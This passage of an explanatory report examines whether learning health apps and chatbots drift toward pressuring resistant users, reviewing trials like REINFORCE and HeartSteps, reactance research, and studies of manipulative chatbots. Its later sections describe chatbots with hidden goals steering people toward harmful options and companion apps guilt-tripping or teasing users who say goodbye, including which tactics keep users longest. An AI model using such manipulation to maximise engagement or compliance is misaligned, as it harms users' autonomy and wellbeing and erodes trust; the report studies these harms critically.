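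### What the monitors look for

Oralytics and MiWaves run software that checks for failures and emails staff about them. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts these problems into three levels. A red problem harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, and staff must fix it at once. A yellow problem interferes with the algorithm's ability to learn or choose actions. A green problem needs only a written record, so that analysts can account for it later.

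Sending someone an unreasonable number of prompts is a red problem. In Oralytics, staff checked the counts on a dashboard every day. MiWaves automated the check, which covered each decision point and each person's past seven days, and also emailed staff a daily summary of the algorithm's decisions. Neither trial found anyone outside the limits, but the monitors and staff found other faults. On the first day of MiWaves, the team removed some fraudulent participants without telling the algorithm, so one person got the decision meant for another. Early in Oralytics, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled, because a program had stopped waiting too soon and sent blank schedules.

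The limits on prompts include a minimum as well as a maximum, so the monitors treat sending too few prompts as a fault. They check only for technical failures. The 2026 guidelines explicitly exclude "logical factors" such as a bad starting point or a change in how people respond. If an algorithm worked as designed and learned to send more prompts to people who felt guilty about ignoring them, it would pass every check as long as it stayed within the limits.

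### What research oversight adds

University ethics boards approved Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps II before the trials began. A board's approval means more when the system uses a message library, because the board can read every sentence a participant might receive. But it can't review each decision the algorithm later makes, and *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* acknowledges that an approved algorithm can still harm people by sending so many prompts that they tire and drop out. Many clinical trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, which oversees participants' safety and data quality during the trial.

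Informed consent means that people know what they are joining, and the right to withdraw lets them leave. The algorithm's floor prevents it from stopping suggestions completely, but a resistant user can stop them by withdrawing. She has to take that step herself, though, and the people running the study may be urging her to stay.

In HeartSteps II, the algorithm sends fewer walking suggestions to people who don't respond, to give them a break. People who stop providing data are contacted more. A participant who hasn't opened the app for four days gets an automatic text, and after a week a team member phones her. If she skips the morning survey, she gets reminders after three and five days and a call after seven. The messages are polite and the study needs data, but the contact escalates the longer a participant is silent, and none of the limits on the algorithm apply to it.

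Some of these protections exist only because the app is part of a study. A company that sells the same app without doing research on its users generally doesn't need ethics board approval or trial registration, although privacy, consumer or medical-device law may apply, depending on the country and on what the app claims to do. Users may accept terms of service instead of giving research consent. The company can also rewrite the messages at any time and keep whichever version sells or works best.

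A trial also has an end date, after which the library, the chosen times and the availability rules stay in the product only if the company wants them or a law requires them. At the HeartSteps floor, a user who is always available would get about 180 unwanted suggestions in a year. A company with no plans for later analysis could remove the floor, which would help her. It could remove the ceiling for the same reason, and then a user who responds well might never get a day without a suggestion. Trella and colleagues say in the 2026 guidelines that monitoring should continue when an app becomes part of ordinary health care.

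### What the limits cost the user

A system that can only send a message or stay silent can adjust little beyond the timing and number of its messages. It can't offer a stretching exercise to a woman with a sore knee, explain a suggestion she misunderstood, or ask whether she still wants to walk more. A library of prewritten messages has the same weakness, since nobody can write a message in advance for every problem. Fixed messages and the two-option menu therefore restrict useful help the most, though they also do the most to prevent pressure.

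Learning from everyone together seems to have been much less of a limitation. Trella and colleagues rebuilt the Oralytics trial as a simulation and ran it 500 times with one shared policy and 500 times with a separate policy for each person. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 with separate ones, and for the worst-off quarter of users it was 43.0 seconds with both. But the simulation kept the trial's two options, so it doesn't show what a system could achieve if it also learned which messages suit whom.

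The floor would be easier to fix, because trials already have a way to exclude people who refuse. HeartSteps counts a user who has switched off suggestions as unavailable, and in the 2015 paper on sample sizes, Liao and colleagues say they have no interest in measuring a suggestion's effect on people who refuse it. Researchers could extend this to someone who has ignored ten suggestions in a row by asking her once whether she wants more and treating her as unavailable unless she says yes. The commercial fitness programme did something similar when it stopped its emails after two failed reminders. The researchers would not learn whether she might have responded later, and their results would describe only people still willing to receive suggestions. But clipping applies only when a person is available, so they could keep the floor for everyone else.

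## What the health trials found

Researchers have tested several adaptive assistants on patients, mostly to find out whether behaviour changed. For a resistant user, it also matters whether the adaptive assistants worked better than simpler messages would have, and whether algorithms that could choose harsher messages chose them more often over time. Nobody designed these trials to look for such escalation, so the evidence on it comes from incidental results.

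### Whether people changed what they did

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE, a trial of text messages for people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers gave 60 patients at a Boston hospital electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their medicine. For six months, 29 patients got a daily text and 31 got none. A contextual bandit picked the kind of text, and its reward was the share of each day's doses that the patient took.

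Patients who got texts took 74.3% of their doses and the others took 67.7%. For someone on one pill a day, that is two more pills a month. After the researchers adjusted for initial differences between the groups, such as education and the number of drugs people took, the gap grew to 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).

This result is less reliable than it looks. Adherence varied between patients more than twice as much as the researchers had planned for. The unadjusted gap is smaller than its standard error, and adjustment doubled the gap. The published interval is also oddly lopsided. If it were centred on 13.6 and ended at 27.1, it would start at about 0.1, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.047 better.

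Patients who reported missing more than one dose in the month before the trial gained 33 points. The difference between them and the other patients could easily be chance (p = 0.214), so it doesn't establish that resistant users benefit more.

*A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (Hochberg, Feraru and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier trial that used feedback messages to encourage walking. It followed 27 inactive people with diabetes for up to 26 weeks. Twenty got daily feedback, chosen at first by a fixed policy and later by a learning algorithm, while the seven in the control group got the same reminder every week. Walking increased over time under the learned policy and declined slightly in the control group. The reported increase in daily walking time was 0.012 minutes each day, or about two extra minutes a day after six months.

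Blood sugar also improved more in the group with daily feedback. However, doctors could change patients' drugs during the study, and the control group had only seven people. Fifty-six percent of the daily feedback group said they had become more active, compared with 67% of the control group.

A more recent app, Bloom, includes a coach called Beebo that runs on a language model. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to use the app with or without the language model for four weeks. On average, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. The share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%.

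Every participant had some version of the app, though, so the study can't show how much of this increase the app caused. Participants knew that researchers were tracking them and received between $126 and $250. The study ran in May and June, and the baseline covered the three months before, so better weather may also have helped.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* summarizes the largest of these trials, in which Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) compared an automated diabetes-prevention programme with human coaches. The 368 participants were overweight adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar that is raised but below the diabetic range. After 12 months, 31.7% of the automated group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a combined target based on weight, activity and blood sugar. At the lower confidence limit, the automated programme was 8.2 percentage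 points behind, close enough to meet the trial's standard for "not worse".

The automated programme consisted of an app and a connected scale, with personalized recommendations and adaptive notifications, according to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that more people started and finished it than the coached programme, but their health outcomes were no better. Two thirds of each group missed the target. The app's average results, though similar to those of human coaches, therefore reveal little about how it treats someone who isn't responding.

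### Whether learning beat simpler messages

REINFORCE did not compare its messages with equally frequent ones from a system that doesn't learn, so its results can't isolate the value of learning. A daily text that said "remember your pills" might have worked just as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues left out a group with generic texts partly because they wanted to test the largest effect the programme could have.

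Hochberg and colleagues sent their learning group daily messages and the comparison group weekly ones, so the groups differed in message frequency as well as in whether the system learned. They had a better comparison within the learning group, because the system chose among the same options by a fixed lottery before the algorithm took over. Changes in activity were significantly better under the learned policy. But the lottery always came first, so the improvement may also reflect other things that changed over time, such as the weather or patients' familiarity with the app.

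The trial of reminder emails for activity monitors did include a group that got randomly varied messages, and the messages chosen by the learning system did not clearly work better than the random ones.

Bloom's trial isolated the effect of the language model. Jörke and colleagues steered Beebo with instructions based on an established coaching programme and on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Beebo adapts to what users tell it, but it did not learn through a reward for users' steps. The group with Beebo gained fewer steps at first and kept up their activity better later, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

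Beebo had a much larger effect on engagement. People who had it spent 5.6 times as long in the app, with no clear gain in activity. A company that measured success by time in the app would have considered Beebo very successful. Attitudes may also have changed. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with Beebo and 0.8 without. The researchers did not test survey differences for significance because they had collected so many measures.

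The six-month average in REINFORCE could also hide a decline like the one in the first HeartSteps trial, where suggestions had less effect when people had recently received several others. REINFORCE patients each received about 177 texts, but only 28 different ones on average, so a typical text was sent to the same patient about six times.

### Whether the personalization was real

A learning system can improve the average without learning anything about its individual users. Both diabetes trials report that their models came to explain more than 40% of the variation in daily behaviour. Lauffenburger and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm was sending more effective messages, but a model can predict behaviour without influencing it. If someone walked a lot yesterday, a model can use that to predict today's walking fairly well, whatever message it sends.

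Lauffenburger and colleagues calculated their figure from the features of the messages alone, which seems to avoid this problem. But the algorithm chose those features partly from the patient's characteristics, so they also reflect who received the message. If the algorithm tended to send one kind of text to people who were already taking their pills, that text would predict good adherence without causing it.

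Grouping patients in the same trial by how they responded suggests that there may have been little to personalize for many of them. Nine responded best to feedback on their recent pill-taking, and four to either that feedback or messages that mentioned loved ones. The other 16 responded about equally to all the messages.

*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later HeartSteps trials, which used learning algorithms, enrolled 198 people between 2019 and 2022. In the analysis described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues found 18 of 63 users for whom the algorithm seemed to have learned a consistent preference, but chance alone could have produced that number.

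The researchers also checked each of the 18 people's results against simulated reruns of that person's data in which suggestions had no effect. For 13 people, the simulations almost never produced a pattern as strong as the real one. For the other five, they produced one often enough that the algorithm may have learned nothing.

Ghosh and colleagues then examined what the algorithm was responding to. For 39 of 60 users, its estimate of a suggestion's value consistently depended on how much their step counts at that time of day had varied over the past week. For 7 of 12 users, it depended on whether they were at home or work or somewhere else. Both counts were higher than in any of the 500 reruns. The estimate depended on app engagement, based on how many screens a user had opened, for 4 of 43 users, which was fewer than chance alone tended to produce.

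The designers had expected engagement to affect how well suggestions worked, and it was the closest thing in the algorithm's data to a sign of someone's interest in being helped. The algorithm had reliably learned where and when suggestions worked, but not whether they worked differently on people who had lost interest in the app.

Trella and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, using data from 72 people. Because the algorithm used one policy for everyone, they tested what it had learned about 16 situations instead of about individual users. The table shows three of those situations.

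| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing (about 28 seconds), prompts at 20% of recent opportunities, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Unlikely |
| Morning, good brushing (about 100 seconds), prompts at 45% of recent opportunities, app opened the day before | A prompt does not help | Unlikely |
| Morning, poor brushing (about 28 seconds), prompts at 45% of recent opportunities, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Likely |

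A user who brushes badly and ignores the app looks resistant. There was good evidence for prompting such a user in the evening if she had received few prompts lately. In the morning, after more prompts, the algorithm's prediction that another would help appeared just as certain, but the evidence for it could be due to chance in the algorithm's random choices.

The paper leaves the trial's main question, whether prompts improved brushing, to a separate analysis. A second phase, which the team had hoped to start in spring 2025, appears to be under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of a trial registration, lists 230 participants, a start date in January 2026 and an end date in September 2027. Everyone will get the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group will get the coaching. The trial should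 show whether the coaching works, but not whether a learning algorithm works better than a fixed schedule.

### Whether the messages became harsher

REINFORCE provides the most direct evidence on drift. Its library of 128 texts included some that warned about the consequences of skipping medicine, some that described the benefits of taking it, and some that were neutral. The bandit could choose any of them, and its reward counted only pills, with no penalty for relying on warnings if they had worked best.

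With real patients, the algorithm chose warnings, a harsher option, fairly often at first and less often as the trial went on. Texts about benefits were uncommon for the first two months and then became more common.

This is still weak evidence. The algorithm had almost no data at the beginning, so the early warnings may reflect its starting point more than anything it had learned. Only 29 patients received texts, and the researchers described the trend without testing it. The trend also combines all of those patients, so warnings could have become rarer overall while becoming more common for the few who kept missing doses, the people for whom drift matters. A warning about the complications of diabetes is also mild compared with telling someone that she is letting her children down.

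Some of the trial's other results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Patients took 81% of their doses on days with a warning and 76% on days with a text about benefits. Adherence was highest when warnings, or feedback on recent pill-taking, came two days in a row. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that these messages may need reinforcing. But the algorithm sent more of its warnings early in the trial, when the novelty of the pill bottles may have been improving adherence anyway, so the warnings may look more effective than they were.

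A more important change was that, as the trial went on, more patients received texts that referred to loved ones, which the researchers call social reinforcement. Such a text can be warm, or it can make a patient feel guilty about her family. An auditor who counted only warnings would conclude that the algorithm had become gentler, even if the mentions of family felt like pressure.

The trial also provides some evidence about the people who respond least. In an exploratory analysis, patients who had reported missing more doses before the trial responded better than others to texts about benefits, and less well to feedback on how many days they had taken their medicine. For someone who often forgets, that feedback is mostly a report of failure. This suggests that an algorithm could learn to be kinder to people who struggle because kindness works better on them.

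In the walking trial, the harshest message was polite: "You need to exercise to reach your activity goals", followed by a reminder to exercise tomorrow. On average, people walked less the day after receiving it. But the effect depended on the order of the messages, and a criticism could help if praise followed it the next day. A system that learns such sequences could keep sending a discouraging message because it makes the next one work better. Hochberg and colleagues chart how the algorithm's accuracy changed over time, but not how often it chose each message, so their results don't show whether criticism became more common.

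The most effective message told patients that they were exercising more than the average person in their group, but the trial had no such groups. The researchers also allowed the system to criticize people who had already met their goals, because they did not want to limit what the algorithm could learn. The results show that a step towards manipulation can sound kind, since the false compliment earned more reward than a reprimand. The algorithm was rewarded only for patients' walking, regardless of whether its messages were true.

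One group of four patients tended to walk less after any message. Sorting 18 people into three groups will always leave someone in the lowest one, so some of this may be noise. If the effect was real, the best choice for those four was probably to send no message, which the algorithm could do. But the system learned a single model from everyone's data, so the other patients' responses influenced what these four received. Trella and colleagues note that John Piette's pain-care trial also pooled its patients' data. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) had set out the plan for that work.

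The HeartSteps and Oralytics algorithms didn't choose the wording of messages, but they could still send too many. In two HeartSteps trials, a separate algorithm spread out messages that encouraged people to get up after sitting for a long time, aiming for an average of 1.5 a day. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) found that it met this target on average across 82 people but not for each person, so some people could get more messages than the designers intended.

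Beebo, which wrote its own messages, drew the opposite complaint, that it was too accommodating. One user said that it accepted whatever he proposed and that "no trainer worth their fee would do that". Another felt that it was talking her out of exercise by offering to make the plan easier. Several others praised its gentleness, and one said that, unlike other apps, it had not made her feel pressured or guilty.

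These users wanted different amounts of pushing and could say how much, but step counts don't measure that preference. Someone who asks her coach to be tougher has agreed to a method as well as a goal. If a system learned from her steps that toughness works and then applied it to everyone, the users who had welcomed the gentle approach would get something they had not asked for.

### What researchers asked the participants

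The trials measured pill-taking, steps and brushing in great detail, but measured how people felt about the messages much less. Hochberg and colleagues asked patients four yes-or-no questions, which covered whether they had become more active, whether the messages had helped them start or keep up exercise, and whether they had received enough messages. Patients had no way to answer that there had been too many, so one who felt swamped could truthfully say that she had received enough.

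REINFORCE patients completed a survey at the end, but Lauffenburger and colleagues report only on adherence. One of their checks notes that three patients in the group with texts and one in the control group stopped using their pill bottles for at least 30 days, but they don't give the reasons. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but a patient who was tired of daily texts might well have stopped using the bottle.

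Researchers studied how much people used the diabetes-prevention app over 12 months and which features they found useful. A person can find a reminder useful and still resent it, so these answers don't measure pressure either.

The Bloom study came closest. Jörke and colleagues asked participants how much they had shared in decisions about their exercise plans. The score rose slightly with Beebo and fell slightly without it. The remarks about pressure and guilt come from the study's long interviews with participants. But all the participants had at least begun to think about becoming more active, so the study can't show how Beebo would treat someone who doesn't want to exercise.

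Analyses can also leave out people who stop responding. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reused data from the first HeartSteps trial but removed everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 of 37 participants. Ghosh and colleagues excluded 28 of 91 users because they had been available too rarely for reliable estimates. Both exclusions make statistical sense, since these users provided little or no data to learn from, but they also remove some of the people most likely to have found the suggestions unwelcome.

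Sometimes the data can't show who refused. In the HeartSteps trials that Meng and colleagues studied, users could tell the app not to disturb them, which was one of several reasons for counting someone as unavailable. The system should have stored these reasons separately, but by mistake it recorded only whether the user was available at each moment. The records therefore don't distinguish a user who had silenced the app from one who had just come back from a long walk.

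## What pressure does to people who resist

Psychologists have a theory that predicts that people will resist more when pressured, and they have found this backlash in many experiments. But the effect is too weak and uneven for designers to rely on it to keep a learning system from pressuring resistant users. The system would stop without their help only if pressure consistently backfired.

### The urge to do the opposite

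In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when something threatens a person's freedom to act, the person becomes motivated to restore it. For example, a woman who was about to go for a walk may stay in because an app told her she must go. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces how Brehm's idea, reactance, spread through social psychology, therapy and communication research.

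James Dillard and Lijiang Shen made reactance to health messages measurable by treating it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts that arises when people perceive a threat to their freedom. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used Dillard and Shen's questions about the threat. Participants rated whether the video "tried to make a decision for me" or "tried to pressure me", and then how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry it made them.

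*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies. Forceful wording made people angrier than gentle wording did, with a correlation of 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Angrier people were less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. Multiplying the two correlations gives a rough estimate of how forceful wording affects persuasion by making people angry, and it is only about −0.05. Even that may overstate the effect, because a message is more likely to anger people who already disagree with it.

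*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of personal health messages with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same pattern. The forceful messages typically used words such as "must", and the gentle ones used words such as "could" or "consider" (Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). Reactance was consistently but weakly associated with less persuasion. The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so a designer can't prevent reactance just by limiting the number of "musts".

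Machines can provoke reactance too. In *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats that change their own settings, people reported more anger and more negative thoughts when they got no clear explanation for the change.

Warnings seem to provoke less reactance than commands. In the 2025 analysis, messages about what people stood to lose produced no more reactance than messages about what they stood to gain, although this finding was based on only six comparisons. A system that learned to avoid reactance might therefore drop "you must walk today" and keep "you are putting your heart at risk".

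Not every resistant user feels reactance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists two other motives, reluctance to change and concern about deception. Softer wording alone does little to reduce either.

### Fear and guilt

The best evidence that a harsher message can earn more reward comes from research on fear. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who got one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

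Fear worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they have to repeat, such as exercising. It also worked better when the message assured people that they could take the recommended step and that it would help. *Threatening communication*, an earlier analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, used stricter criteria. It included only studies that varied both the threat and this kind of assurance and that measured behaviour, and six qualified. Tannenbaum and colleagues list it among the analyses that found negative effects, so the disagreement partly reflects which studies each analysis included.

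A frightening message can also be plain persuasion, if the danger is real and the message describes it accurately. Guilt is closer to what the walking app might try on the woman who ignored its suggestions, but the evidence that it works is weaker. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) pooled 26 results. Stronger appeals made people feel guiltier (a correlation of 0.29) and angrier (0.24), but the amount of guilt they aroused did not predict how much they changed attitudes or intentions. On average, then, guilt appeals make people angrier with no clear benefit, though they may still work well on some individuals.

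### How counsellors answer resistance

American addiction counsellors tried for decades to break resistance through confrontation. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces the practice largely to Synanon, a community of recovering addicts founded in 1958, whose members attacked and ridiculed one another in group sessions. By the mid-1970s more than 500 programmes had copied it. At Hazelden, a well-known treatment centre, a patient sat in a "hot seat" while the others went through a checklist made up almost entirely of character defects.

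Trials did not support confrontational treatment. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned 46 patients to ordinary alcoholism treatment with or without intensive encounter groups, and found no significant difference in drinking after six months. In an American trial, patients dropped out of a confrontational group four times as often as from a behavioural one, and those who finished did no better. White and Miller conclude that four decades of research had produced no trial showing that confrontation worked. Miller created a rival method, so their conclusion is not neutral, but other researchers ran these trials. The treatment was much harsher than any message a walking app would send.

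White and Miller think confrontation survived in addiction counselling because it seemed to confirm the belief behind it. Counsellors thought addicts were in denial, so they attacked them, then took their defensiveness as more denial. One experiment showed that counsellors could raise and lower the same client's resistance within a session by switching between confronting and listening. A designer can make the same mistake by taking ignored prompts as a sign that a user needs firmer ones.

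Miller's rival method is motivational interviewing, the counselling style that the exercise coach Beebo followed. Resnicow and McMaster (2012), in *Motivational Interviewing*, explain how it handles reluctance. The counsellor first repeats the client's reasons for not changing, without arguing. To someone who eats a lot of fast food, the counsellor might say that it is a treat, cheap and easy to fit into a busy life. The client doesn't have to defend the habit and can start thinking about it. The counsellor may then present the reasons for and against changing together ("on the one hand… on the other"), offer several options and say outright that the client is free to decide, including not to change.

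Even when a client is silent, the counsellor can respond by remarking that the client doesn't seem to feel like talking today. Similarly, an assistant could tell the woman who ignored ten suggestions that the walks don't seem to fit her life at the moment, and ask whether she wants to change the plan or stop.

Motivational interviewing is gentle, but it has a goal, and some practitioners think counsellors should tell clients so. One of its techniques is close to a trick. When a client seems stuck, the counsellor may exaggerate the case against change ("so you see no benefit in changing"), expecting the client to argue back. This uses reactance, and it works partly because the client doesn't see the purpose. Resnicow and McMaster warn that it can backfire. A language model could learn this technique as easily as it could learn the listening techniques.

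The method appears to work particularly well for people who start out resistant, and may be counterproductive for those already highly motivated. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, which pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, similarly found that highly reactant patients did considerably better (by 0.79 standard deviations) with less directive therapy. If the same is true of apps, insistence may work worst on the users who ignore the most prompts.

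### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Researchers have begun to test manipulative messages from language models on people. Most of the participants were asking for advice, so the experiments show what manipulation can do to cooperative users rather than resistant ones.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three chatbots and rated the options again. The first chatbot tried to help the user, the second had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

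In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial decisions, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative chatbots. The paper gives two rates for the neutral one, 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way.

Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful, depending on the version and the kind of decision. The chatbot with the list of tactics usually chose pleasant ones. In emotional decisions, it tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in 5%. It did not learn this preference from rewards, but rewarding a system for compliance would do little to discourage it.

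Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured beliefs more finely. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot everyday questions on topics such as investing or loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but in both directions, and the median change was close to zero.

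The researchers then ran existing tools for detecting manipulative or deceptive language on the conversations. The tools' results had almost no relationship to how far people's beliefs moved. The best predictor, an overall persuasiveness score, had a correlation of only 0.14. An auditor who searches a message log for guilt and urgency will therefore find pressuring messages, but can't assume those are the ones that changed people's minds.

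Both experiments measured people's views straight after the conversation, but *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) followed 120 people for a week. Each completed twelve tasks with messages that were neutral or appealed to authority, urgency, majority opinion or the common good. The messages were scored on an index from 0 to 1 that combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction. Authority scored highest at 0.58, followed by urgency at 0.53, majority opinion at 0.49 and the common good at 0.46, while neutral messages scored 0.22. After a week, a separate index of how long the effects lasted was still higher for authority than for neutral messages, at 0.61 against 0.32.

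These results are hard to use here. The index adds compliance and emotional reaction together, so a message that people obeyed calmly can score the same as one that upset them and that they ignored. Every participant also saw every kind of message, so it is unclear how the researchers could trace someone's behaviour a week later to any one kind. The paper also reports an effect size of 0.41, but its test result implies about 0.19.

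Manipulation can reduce trust once people find out about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half of them saw its manipulative tactics pointed out on screen as the conversation went on. They moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others, and trusted its intentions much less.

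Afterwards the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been doing, and trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. Everyone had talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show whether trust fell because of the conversation or because of being told. But it suggests that one company's manipulation can make people warier of other companies' assistants. A reward based on the behaviour of a system's own users would not reflect that loss, and those users might never learn what the system had done.

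### When the user says goodbye

The closest match to a resistant user is someone saying goodbye to a chatbot on a companion app, which offers the chatbot as a friend or partner. The user has clearly said what they want, but the app may earn more if they stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the chatbots reply to these goodbyes.

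In one audit, a language model played the user, chatting briefly with six popular chatbot apps and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none. The audit doesn't show why the chatbots replied this way. The companies may have designed the replies, or the models may have picked them up in training.

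The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

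| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
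| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative line kept people longer than a plain goodbye did, so a system rewarded for time in the chat would learn to use them all. The hint worked by making people curious. With the other lines, anger led people to send more messages but did not keep them in the chat longer. One participant answered the arm-grabbing line with "Are you threatening me?", which a system that counts messages would record as a success.

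Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Among those who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured the chatbot that had pleaded with them. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little after a single 15-minute conversation, but it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

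The last column shows which tactics cause resentment. Pleading gained 26 seconds over a plain goodbye and raised the intention to quit by 24 points. The hint gained 82 seconds without raising the intention to quit, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than the plain goodbye. A company that tracked both how long people stayed and whether they quit would drop the pleading and keep the hint.

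That column calls for caution because it records what people said they would do after reading one line, not whether anyone deleted an app. The plain goodbye was also curter in the second study ("Okay. That's all for now"), so the hint may look harmless partly by comparison with a rather cold reply.

### One day or three months

A message that gets more compliance now can also make more people quit later, so which message scores better can depend on how long the system is measured. In an invented example, a walking app sends each user one message a day. A polite message adds 40 steps, and 0.5% of the remaining users delete the app each day. A guilt message adds 90 steps, but 4% of the remaining users leave each day. Averaged over everyone who starts, the guilt message adds more total steps at first, but the polite message adds more over a long enough period.

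| Message (invented figures) | Steps gained on day 1 | Steps gained over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 40 | 2,905 |
| Guilt | 90 | 2,193 |

A system scored over one day chooses the guilt message, while one scored over three months chooses the polite message. The guilt message stays ahead for almost two months, so a four-week trial would favor the wrong message. A system that gives little weight to results more than a week away would also choose the guilt message.

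The answer depends on how many people quit, which none of the chatbot experiments measured. The fourfold dropout from confrontational group therapy shows that pressure can drive many people away, but a phone message is easier to dismiss than a room full of accusers.

### People who comply, feel bad and stay

Suppose one user hates the guilt messages but doesn't leave, perhaps because her doctor checks the app or because she believes she deserves the scolding. If people like her delete the app no more often than people who get polite messages, guilt messages add 6,536 steps per person over 90 days, more than twice as many as polite ones. Scoring the system over a longer period only widens the gap.

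With these figures, only about one user in six has to be like her for guilt messages to outperform polite ones across the whole group. Sending guilt messages to everybody would then score better on the system's own measure, even though it drives some users away.

The experiments give some hints about who these users might be. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful financial option. Many of the people who answered the companion chatbots politely had already said they wanted to leave. Neither finding shows that such people would put up with months of pressure, but both suggest that people can comply out of self-doubt or good manners as well as agreement.

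Resnicow and McMaster describe a theory of motivation which holds that change driven by guilt, shame or other people's pressure tends to be less lasting than change that fits a person's own values. An assistant can keep these users going by renewing the guilt every morning, so the weakness would show only after the messages stopped, when the system no longer receives a reward. To detect it, researchers would have to switch the messages off for a while and see who keeps walking.

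The system's data would also become more misleading over time. Suppose half the users in the invented example leave at a rate of 4% a day and the other half are like this woman. After two months of guilt messages, about nine in ten of the people still using the app would be like her. Their records would show extra steps almost every day and very few deletions.

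## What language models learn when the user's response is the reward

An assistant built on a language model, software that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can write new messages instead of choosing from a fixed list. It can ask the woman who ignored its walking suggestions whether her knee hurts, suggest stretching instead, or tell her that her children may have to grow up without her.

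A language model also learns differently from a bandit, which keeps a reward estimate for each message. The model may never write the same reply twice, so its policy assigns a probability to every possible reply in every possible conversation. Training shifts those probabilities by adjusting billions of numbers inside the model. If a reply about one user's children earns a high reward, the adjustment also makes similar replies to similar people more likely. The model can therefore learn a tactic that no designer listed and use it in new wording.

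Companies train their models to avoid harmful replies before releasing them, which might prevent this. A model may then write cruel messages too rarely for the reward to reinforce them.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

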